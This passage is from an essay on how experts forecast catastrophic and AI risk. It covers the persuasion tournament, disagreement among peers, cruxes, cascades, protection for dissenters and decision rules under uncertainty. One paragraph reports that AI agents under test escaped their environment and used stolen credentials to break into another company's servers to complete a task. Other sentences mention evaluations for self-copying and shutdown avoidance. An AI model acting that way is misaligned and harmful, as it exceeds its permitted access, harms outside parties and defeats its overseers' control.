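Even independent errors may fail to cancel if a few are enormous. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) found that the errors in a large set of expert forecasts had very fat tails, meaning that huge misses were far more common than under a bell curve. With such errors, the average may not become more stable as more experts are added. Analysts can estimate correlations and error sizes from questions with known answers, but for a catastrophe that has never happened, they have to guess figures such as a correlation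 of *r* = 0.3.

### Why tail estimates are hard to check

Suppose a forecaster gives 1,000 unrelated events a probability of 1 in 1,000 each, and none of them happens. If her probabilities are correct, the chance of this is 37 percent (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). If the events are ten times rarer than she said, the chance is 90 percent. That is only about 2.5 times as high, so her record is weak evidence that the risks are lower than she said. Hardly anyone will ever make even 1,000 such forecasts about unrelated events.

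Scoring rules don't solve this problem. The most common one, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. If a disaster does not happen, a forecast of 1 percent scores less than 0.0001 worse than a forecast of 0.1 percent. For an everyday event that does happen, the scores for forecasts of 60 and 70 percent differ by 0.07, about 700 times as much. A forecaster's reputation will therefore depend almost entirely on everyday questions.

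Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 tournament to work around some of these problems.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

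From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general, and the others were superforecasters. According to an account Hadshar wrote with the institute, the tournament had four stages, in which participants made their own forecasts and then worked in teams to refine their forecasts and written reasons. The institute offered prizes for good written reasons.

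The tournament also had to reward forecasts about 2050 and 2100 without waiting for the answers, so it used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say. Those whose predictions of the others were most accurate scored highest. This rewards people for thinking carefully about the arguments others find persuasive, but it can't expose an error that everyone shares.

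The totals below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the figures for AI come from Hadshar. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and counted a fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction. The experts in the last two rows are AI specialists.

| Median probability by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
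|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20 percent | 9 percent |
| Extinction from any cause | 6 percent | 1 percent |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12 percent | 2.13 percent |
| Extinction from AI | 3 percent | 0.38 percent |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were.

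The tournament's format may partly explain why discussion changed few minds. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous users, where replies often took more than a week. Another had wanted to set up calls because it was difficult to explore disagreements in written comment threads. A commenter noted that 51 percent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The finding therefore applies to this kind of discussion, and the institute later tried a more direct debate between sceptics and people concerned about AI.

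People who scored well on reciprocal scoring gave lower risk estimates, but this may not be evidence that superforecasters judge risk better. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so their higher scores may only reflect how well they know each other.

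### The first answers

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields. Both did much better than members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. It appeared slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but not more accurate than extending the trend.

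Superforecasters and experts had similar overall scores but made their errors in different areas. On four measures of AI progress (three benchmarks and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad), superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. For the Olympiad result, which came in July 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 percent. Superforecasters did better on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable power to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, while experts expected $3.50, and the real price was $7.50. In these cases superforecasters expected less change than experts did, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on hydrogen.

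The institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about any long-term risk. This result gives no clear reason to discount the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, but it is weak evidence because the questions overlap. If the errors on different questions had a correlation of only 0.1, the 38 questions would provide about as much information as eight independent ones.

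A survey after the tournament gives a better idea of how much the AI surprises should matter. The superforecasters who answered it gave a median 0.225 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Assuming that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, they gave a median 1 percent chance of human extinction by 2100. The experts' corresponding medians were 2 and 6 percent. So a superforecaster who became certain that such AI was coming might raise her estimate about fourfold and still be well below the experts. Most of the disagreement was about what happens after the technology arrives, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about that.

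### Forecasts that depend on the pace of AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked LEAP, its regular panel of AI experts, about risk separately for different rates of AI progress. The ninth round, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026, used the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median chance of a catastrophe caused by AI in each scenario.

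| Catastrophe from AI by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08 percent | 1 percent |
| 2050 | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| 2100 | 2 percent | 10 percent |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Each column gives the risk under one scenario, so an overall forecast also depends on how likely each scenario is. An expert who gave the rapid scenario a 25 percent chance and the slow one 75 percent would get 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2, or 4 percent by 2100. Quoting the 10 percent without saying that it assumes the rapid scenario would more than double her estimate of the risk. If she thought something between the two scenarios was possible, she would need an estimate for that too.

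In the same round, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts and 70 percent among superforecasters. The two thresholds are even further from equivalent than those in Saeri and colleagues' study. Fifty deaths is the much lower one, so it probably accounts for most of the estimated probability.

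Short-term forecasts give some idea of whether the panel has corrected its earlier underestimates. In the previous round, experts and superforecasters predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a person. Their medians were 3.4 and 3.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

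### Biological risk and a capability that came early

The institute's 2025 study of AI and biological weapons shows why such errors matter for estimates of harm. In it, 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

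Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. A government that had used the panel's dates would have planned for a risk of 0.3 percent, when the panel's own reasoning implied a risk closer to 1.5 percent. In a related scenario, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the panel estimated that protection against misuse of the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA would together lower the risk from 1.25 percent to 0.4 percent.

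The true risk did not necessarily rise fivefold when o3 passed the test. A later experiment measured more directly how much language models help in practice. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks of the kind needed to build a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use language models from mid-2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

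| Share of novices who complete all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8 percent | 16 percent |
| Median virologist's prediction | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| Median prediction overall | 12 percent | 27 percent |
| Actual result | 6.6 percent | 5.2 percent |

The actual difference was between about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from AI, but it rules out anything like the predicted 27 percent. AI had passed a virology test sooner than forecasters expected, but they then overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab. The virologists knew the work best but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner.

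Parry and colleagues questioned 65 of the forecasters again after telling them the result. Their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and their estimates became much less spread out. This had not happened during the tournament, despite four months of argument. But the forecasters had also seen one another's estimates by then, so some of them may have been adjusting to the group rather than responding to the evidence.

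## Finding the causes of disagreement and protecting dissent

Forecasters may move closer together, as those in Parry and colleagues' study did, because they have studied good evidence or because they have seen each other's answers. In the second case, they may have learned nothing about the risk. Philosophers have argued for years about how much, if at all, another person's disagreement should change someone's view.

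### Should equally informed people meet halfway?

David Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each share is $43, and the other calculates $45. They have done this for years, and when they disagreed, each was right about half the time. Christensen thinks each friend should be about equally confident in the two answers. He also thinks two weather forecasters with equally good records should take account of each other's forecasts if they study the same data and one puts the chance of rain at 55 percent and the other at 45 percent. Philosophers call people epistemic peers when they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it.

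Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends this "equal weight view" by arguing that rejecting it has an absurd consequence. Suppose that whenever two peers disagree about which horse won a race, one of them could reasonably be 70 percent confident that she is right. After 100 disagreements, she could conclude that she had been right about 70 times and was a much better judge than her peer, without having checked any of the results.

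The main objection to meeting halfway is that it can ignore the evidence. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Thomas Kelly describes two people whose shared evidence supports a probability of 20 percent. One says 20 percent, and the other misjudges the evidence and says 80. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50, although only one made a mistake. Two people can also both misread evidence that supports 30 percent, one saying 70 and the other 90. They then average their answers to 80 and count the result as reasonable.

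Kelly instead proposes weighing the original evidence together with the fact that others read it differently. In another of his examples, several colleagues independently examine a mathematician's correct proof and all declare it unsound. Kelly thinks she should become less confident, even though she was right. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out another problem with the equal weight view: anyone who accepts it has to become less sure of it, because able philosophers reject it.

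People who accept the equal weight view still have to choose a rule for pooling their estimates. Suppose one member of a risk panel puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent. If they treat each other as peers and average their probabilities, both should move to about 5 percent, which halves the first estimate and multiplies the second by 50. If they take the geometric mean of their odds instead, both move to about 1 percent, and each estimate changes about tenfold.

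Experts who disagree may also have good reason not to treat each other as peers. In a version of the restaurant case that Elga discusses, two friends work out each person's share of the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. A person who finds the other answer insane can reasonably favour her own, unless her friend finds hers equally insane and each of them has turned out to be right in past disputes like this. Friends who often eat out together would know who had been right before, but experts can't check this for forecasts of human extinction because nobody has a record of correct ones.

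Without a track record, people judge each other by their opinions on related questions. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so she does not regard Beth as a peer on abortion and need not move halfway toward Beth's view. If the disagreement goes deep enough, Elga accepts that his view gives no definite answer. The panel member at 10 percent could reason as Ann does, because she probably thinks her colleague is also wrong about how fast AI will improve and whether it will seek power. On Kelly's view, whoever judged the evidence better should move less, but each of them will believe they judged it better.

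Neither theory therefore settles what estimate these two experts should give. The minister who receives their estimates has an easier problem. Kelly accepts that an outsider who knows only the two opinions and cannot examine the evidence can reasonably average them. The experts can examine the evidence, so they should try to find out why they differ.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

*Why They Disagree*, an analysis of podcast debates about AI risk, sorts the premises of each side into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A panel could sensibly start by sorting its own disagreements this way. Its members may mean different outcomes by "catastrophe", or they may disagree about what AI systems can do now, what would happen next, or which outcomes are bad. An experiment might settle a dispute about what AI can do, but not one about what "catastrophe" should cover.

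*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the most thorough attempt so far to find the causes of a disagreement about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to its original tournament, where months of discussion had changed few minds. It used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

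The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. It chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates.

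| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10 percent | 0.12 percent | 0.0001 to 2 percent |
| Concerned participants | 25 percent | 20 percent | 2.4 to 55 percent |

Most of the concerned group's fall from 25 to 20 percent probably came from something other than persuasion. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates said that governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously, which had happened outside the project after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

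Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the lack of agreement. One was that the groups had not listened to or understood each other. The researchers found moderate evidence against this. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could list the other's best arguments. However, some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and people can list an argument without understanding it well.

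Disagreement about what would happen by 2030 explained little of the gap between the groups, while disagreement about the longer term explained much more. Both groups thought that AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the concerned. But the concerned group's median estimate of the year by which AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

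The sceptics gave a median 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. The concerned group gave 40 percent. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", but a government that read only the estimates for 2100 would think that only the concerned group was worried.

The last explanation was that the groups disagreed about more than AI. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after a more intelligent species, ours, reached their continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideal reasoners with the same starting probabilities cannot disagree once they all know each other's conclusions. But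 these groups clearly had different starting probabilities, and *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical ones is doubtful in practice.

Adversarial collaboration has done somewhat better elsewhere. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had tried it. About 34 percent reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Scholars who run a joint experiment usually get a result within a few years, whereas the 22 participants were arguing about outcomes as far off as 2100.

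### What a crux can and cannot do

To show what a good crux looks like, the Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a concerned person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a certain event will happen by 2030. If it does, her estimate will fall to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7 percent. Weighted by their chances, the two answers give her present estimate:

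0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

If a forecaster puts the risk at 25 percent, the estimates she might hold after learning whether an event happened, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, must average 25 percent. If she expected the news to lower her estimate on average, she should lower it today. For example, she may think it unlikely that anyone will convincingly prove that some method of controlling advanced AI works. Such a proof would lower her estimate by almost 19 points, while its absence would raise it by less than 5. If she would stay at 25 percent either way, the question would not be a crux for her. The participants found that near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress were weak cruxes, although people argue about them constantly.

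In the institute's matching example for a sceptic, the sceptic's estimate starts at 1 percent, rises to 3.4 percent if a different event happens, and falls to 0.4 percent if it doesn't. These are strong cruxes by the study's standards. The researchers found a question roughly this informative for at least half the people in each group, but its answer would be worth only 5 to 10 percent as much as knowing for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

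By the same arithmetic, a sceptic can't consistently expect to change her mind a great deal, though she may end up doing so. If she puts the risk at 0.1 percent, she can give at most a 10 percent chance to news that would raise her estimate to 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent risk already accounts for her whole estimate.

The participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the group made forecasts on the most promising. The best crux shared by both sides was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theory, while several more years without one would reassure the concerned group. Averaged over both possible answers, learning the result would reduce the gap between a typical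 pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 percent. A surprising answer could have a larger effect. The institute did not ask how people would respond if several surprises came together.

Most of the other strong cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned group cared most about whether research on controlling AI was succeeding, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. A government that wanted to bring the groups together would have to pay for both kinds of evidence.

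An expert group would also have to agree in advance on which events count as evidence of danger. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. A worried participant could treat this as the demonstration the sceptics had asked for, while a sceptic could treat it as a security failure by software that went too far in completing its task. Rosenberg and colleagues had anticipated this problem, pointing out that someone who thinks dangerous AI is unlikely will expect most events that meet a question's wording to be fairly harmless, and will change her estimate less when one occurs.

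### How experts can agree without evidence

A panel that agrees may have a different problem. Suppose a new reactor design is dangerous, and ten experts give their verdicts aloud, one after another. Each starts by thinking the design is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each also has private evidence, which points to the correct verdict two times in three, and announces whichever verdict seems more likely given that evidence and the earlier verdicts. The first two experts' evidence happens to be misleading.

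| Expert | Private evidence | What she can infer from earlier verdicts | Her verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Nothing | Safe |
| 2 | Safe | One person had evidence of safety | Safe |
| 3 | Dangerous | Two people had evidence of safety | Safe |
| 4 to 10 | Dangerous | Still only two people had evidence of safety | Safe |

The third expert has one piece of evidence that the design is dangerous and two that it is safe, so she reasonably says "safe". The fourth knows that she would have said so whatever her own evidence was, so he learns nothing from her answer and is in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade, and it happens here even though none of the experts is lazy or timid. The verdict is unanimous, but eight of the ten had evidence of danger, and if they had pooled what they knew, the odds would have been 64 to 1 that the design was dangerous. About a fifth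 of such panels reach the wrong verdict, and adding more experts doesn't help.

Repeated use of one source produces a similar illusion. If five reports take a probability from the same book, a reader may count five opinions when there is only one. Nathaniel Cooke (not the Roger Cooke of the classical model) complains that some members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, have accepted Toby Ord's table of existential risks uncritically. Ord's estimate of 3 percent for engineered pandemics is an informal judgement, and repeating it does not make it more accurate.

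Deferring to peers can be reasonable for each expert and still harm the group. In the institute's study, one of the most informative questions for both camps was whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. The researchers think this is probably because people expect their peers to respond to genuine new information. But if ten experts are each waiting for the other nine to change their minds, the group may fail to respond to good evidence and may follow a respected member who is confident but wrong.

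A field can also agree because of who joined it. Suppose 1,000 students read the same arguments about AI, and 100 conclude that the risk is serious. Fifty of those 100 go to work on the risk, along with ten of the other 900. A survey of this field would find that 50 of its 60 members, or 83 percent, think the risk is serious, although only 10 percent of the students were convinced. Selection works in the opposite direction at a company that builds AI if the most worried people never apply.

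Departures also change the balance of opinion in a group. Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, said in 2024 that about half of the company's roughly 30 staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had left, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. He believed they left for reasons like his own, including a fear that the company was unprepared. If he was right about their reasons, a survey of the remaining staff would have found less worry than one taken a year earlier, even if nobody had changed their mind.

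### Cremer and Kemp's criticism of existential-risk research

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who studied existential risk at research institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated their own field. This approach combined the hope that technology will transform humanity, an ethics that adds up everyone's well-being, and the belief that the distant future matters most. Few people hold all three views. Cremer and Kemp argued that the field had built these views into its definitions by counting the loss of a technologically advanced future as a catastrophe comparable to extinction. They also thought the field was too small, too uniform and too dependent on a few funders. They wanted more varied researchers and methods, and more democratic control over decisions about risk.

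Nathaniel Cooke makes the related complaint that existential-risk researchers pay most attention to hazards. Specialists in disaster reduction distinguish a hazard, such as an earthquake, from people's exposure to it, their vulnerability, and their capacity to cope. If terrorists released an engineered virus, humanity might die out largely because governments responded badly. A panel of virologists may carefully estimate the risk of a release but never discuss how governments would respond. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil review the assumptions behind scenarios of AI catastrophe, which often treat AI as an autonomous agent that seizes power.

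One reply to Cremer and Kemp is that wanting to prevent human extinction doesn't require an unusual philosophy, because nearly every moral view condemns the death of 8 billion people. This is a good reply about extinction, but a weaker one about "a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects", because people disagree about which prospects are worth having. Some of the AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026 disagreed about whether handing control to AI successors would be a loss at all. Another reply is that democratic control might not improve the estimates, since voters can also neglect rare or distant dangers. But a panel can ask the public which outcomes to count without asking it to estimate probabilities.

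The dispute about funding is harder to judge. Cremer and Kemp reported that some senior scholars had tried to stop them from publishing, largely because they feared that funders would withdraw support. But Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was among the field's largest funders, paid for the institute's adversarial collaboration, in which half the participants were sceptics. Its staff also recommended many of the concerned participants, which shows how few routes there are into the field. Even a funder that welcomes criticism may discourage it, because researchers who depend on the funder will guess what it wants.

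### When sharing less can help

When researchers share every result with everyone, a few unlucky results can mislead the whole group. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using computer models of researchers who choose between an old method and a new one. They know how well the old method works. Each researcher uses the method she thinks is better, shares her results with her contacts, and updates her beliefs. Only using the new method produces evidence about it, so if it is better but everyone gives it up too early, the community never finds out.

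In an invented example, six laboratories look for faults in safety equipment. The old test catches 50 percent of faults. The new one could catch either 60 or 40 percent, and in fact catches 60. Two laboratories are 70 percent confident that the new test is better, while the other four doubt it. Those two laboratories each try it on ten faults, and by bad luck one catches three and the other five.

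If all six laboratories see both results, they learn that the new test caught only eight faults out of 20. The two supporters' confidence drops from 70 to 32 percent, and all six use only the old test from then on. Suppose instead that the laboratories form a ring and share results only with their neighbours, with the two supporters on opposite sides. The laboratory that caught five out of ten sees only its own result, stays at 70 percent, and keeps using the new test. Its later results will probably show that the new test is better, and they will spread round the ring.

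Zollman found that the less connected communities in his models reached the truth more often, but took longer. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tried a wider range of settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found that less connected communities were more accurate only where learning was hard, with few researchers, small samples and little difference between the methods. In other settings, well-connected communities were at least as accurate, and faster. In the example, if each laboratory had tested 1,000 faults instead of ten, the new test would almost never have looked worse than the old one.

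The researchers in these models get a stream of results, which nobody gets about extinction. The models therefore give less reason to keep teams apart in research on rare catastrophes, even though that research usually has few researchers and little data, which might seem to favor separation. They are more relevant to the parts of a risk that people can test repeatedly, such as alarms, laboratory filters or methods for monitoring AI. For those, a funder might let two or three teams work separately for a year before they compare results.

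### Comparing the remedies

Having experts record their first estimates privately is the easiest remedy and the most effective one against cascades. If the ten experts in the reactor example had written down their verdicts before anyone spoke, the count would have been eight to two for "dangerous". The Delphi and IDEA methods already include this step. It does not correct for a biased selection of members or a shared source, because experts who have all read the same book can still write down the same number.

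A red team is a group whose job is to attack a plan or a conclusion. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Afghanistan, aimed at a supposed suicide bomber, killed 10 civilians, including children. According to *A Quantum-like Model of Interdependence for Embodied Human–Machine Teams*, the Defense Department's review concluded that a red team challenging the decision might have prevented the strike. That judgement was made in hindsight, and one case can't show how often red teams work. One advantage over a private vote is that a red team looks for objections that no member of the panel believes yet. But colleagues can dismiss its objections because objecting is its job, and a team that shares the panel's training may miss the same flaw.

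Minority reports keep a disagreement visible after the panel has finished. A minister who receives only a median of 0.1 percent will not know that one of the ten experts said 10 percent. Feynman's appendix on the shuttle was close to a minority report, and he had threatened to take his name off the commission's report if the commission left the appendix out. Stubborn members may ask for an appendix too often. A panel can limit this by requiring a dissenter to give a probability, the step in the argument she disputes, and what would change her mind.

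All these remedies depend on people being willing to say what they think. Suppose 20 employees each have a 10 percent chance of reporting a hidden flaw. The chance that nobody reports it is 12 percent. If fear of losing their jobs halves each person's chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does rises to 36 percent.

That is why OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, caused such alarm in October 2026. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press story published by Scripps News, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.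 In their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the three said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* quotes their warning that abrupt dismissals like these "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past".

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company described a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter had disclosed. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that critical debates about safety happened there every day, and that it was about to sign contracts with outside assessors. It did not say what the three had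 shared or with whom.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without those details. A company has to protect some information, and an employee who cares about safety can still break a legitimate rule. By the researchers' account, nearly 400 employees had signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown, so there was open dissent at OpenAI before the dismissals. But an employee with a worrying result to discuss with METR now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs, that one of them was told it was over how he talked to METR, and that the company has not explained what is allowed. She may decide to say nothing, even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. The company could reduce that fear without discussing the three cases by publishing what staff may tell an outside evaluator and letting someone outside the management chain settle disputes about it.

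## Choosing a policy when the probabilities are unreliable

A minister who asks a good panel for the chance of a catastrophe may get answers from 1 to 20 percent. She doesn't always need to find out who is right to choose a policy. Suppose her government has to decide what to do with a vaccine made from a weakened live virus that immunises people as it spreads from person to person. The virus may be safe, or it may evolve to cause a deadly disease.

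Releasing the vaccine now is worth +10 to the country if it is safe and −10,000 if it is dangerous. Delaying for tests is worth +8 if the vaccine is safe, because people get the benefit later. If the vaccine is dangerous, delaying is worth −2,000, because the disease would first appear in a small trial and doctors could contain most of the damage.

### The break-even probability

If *p* is the chance that the vaccine is dangerous, the expected values are:

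Release: 10(1 − p) − 10,000p

Delay: 8(1 − p) − 2,000p

Release and delay have equal expected value when 2(1 − p) = 8,000p, so *p* is about 0.025 percent, or 1 in 4,000. Above that, delay is better. An expert who says 1 percent gets −90 for release and −12 for delay, and one who says 20 percent gets −1,992 and −394. Both favour delay even though their estimates differ twentyfold, so another year of argument between them would not help the minister. She only needs to know which side of 1 in 4,000 the risk is on, so the estimates can help her here, even though Narayanan and Kapoor hold that such estimates are too unreliable to inform policy. A sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million would still choose release.

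The experts agree because the loss from delay is small. If that loss were 200 instead of 2, the break-even probability would be 2.4 percent. The expert whose estimate is 1 percent would then want to release the vaccine, while the expert whose estimate is 20 percent would want to wait.

They also agree only about the two options on the list. If abandoning the vaccine is worth exactly 0, it beats delay whenever the risk is above 0.4 percent, so both experts should prefer it. The example leaves out abandonment for now because governments often control only the timing of a technology, since someone else will develop it anyway. A panel should still check for missing options before relying on an agreement.

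### Rules that use less than a full set of probabilities

Some decision rules don't use probabilities at all. Under maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed, the government picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −10,000 for release and −2,000 for delay, so the government delays.

That answer depends on what the −2,000 stands for. It might be the average result of a trial that would catch a dangerous vaccine four times in five, at no loss, and miss it one time in five. The worst case would then be −10,000 for both options, so maximin could not choose between them, even though testing would prevent four disasters out of five.

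Under minimax regret, a rule from the statistician Leonard Savage, the government works out how far each option could fall short of the best choice in each possible outcome. This shortfall is the option's regret, and the government picks the option whose maximum regret is smallest. Delay falls short by 2 if the vaccine is safe, and release falls short by 8,000 if it is dangerous, so the rule favours delay. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applied the rule to climate policy. It built 100 versions of the models that link climate and economy, worked out policies from them, and looked for the one with the smallest maximum regret across all 100. As the title suggests, the result favoured faster emissions cuts.

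In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a precautionary principle for catastrophic harm. Regulators would take extra measures against a possible catastrophe even if they could not put a reliable probability on it, but they would take into account what the measures cost and any dangers the measures created. If the risk is 0.01 percent, release has the higher expected value, by 1.2. A government that follows Sunstein might well give up the 1.2, as if buying insurance, to avoid any chance of losing 10,000. The principle does not specify how much a government should give up for this protection, so two regulators could apply it faithfully and disagree.

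A regulator can also set a fixed limit on acceptable risk, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of a loss above 5,000. Release breaks this limit at every probability the experts gave. Delay can't break it, because its worst loss is 2,000. If the regulator set the loss threshold at 1,000 instead, both options would break the limit, and it wouldn't help her choose between them.

Fixed limits are easy to explain and apply equally to all applicants, but they don't account for benefits, and they become impossible to verify when the potential harm is enormous. Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers an industrial accident that could kill 50 people intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 per year. Lowering that limit in proportion to the number of deaths gives 1 in 800 billion per year for an event that kills 8 billion people. No safety assessment could show that a new technology meets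 this limit, because the chance of a mistake in the assessment would be far larger.

### When delay is dangerous too

So far the minister's choice has been easy, because delay is best under every rule at the experts' probabilities. Now suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the vaccine is safe and that, during the tests, an epidemic breaks out that it would have stopped. If that happens, release is still worth +10, but delay is worth −12,000.

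| Rule | If only the vaccine can cause a catastrophe | If delay can cause one too |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, expert at 1 percent | Delay | Release |
| Expected value, expert at 20 percent | Delay | Delay |
| Maximin | Delay | Release |
| Minimax regret | Delay | Release |
| Sunstein's principle | Delay | Depends on how the two catastrophes compare |
| At most a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing more than 5,000 | Delay | Neither option is acceptable |

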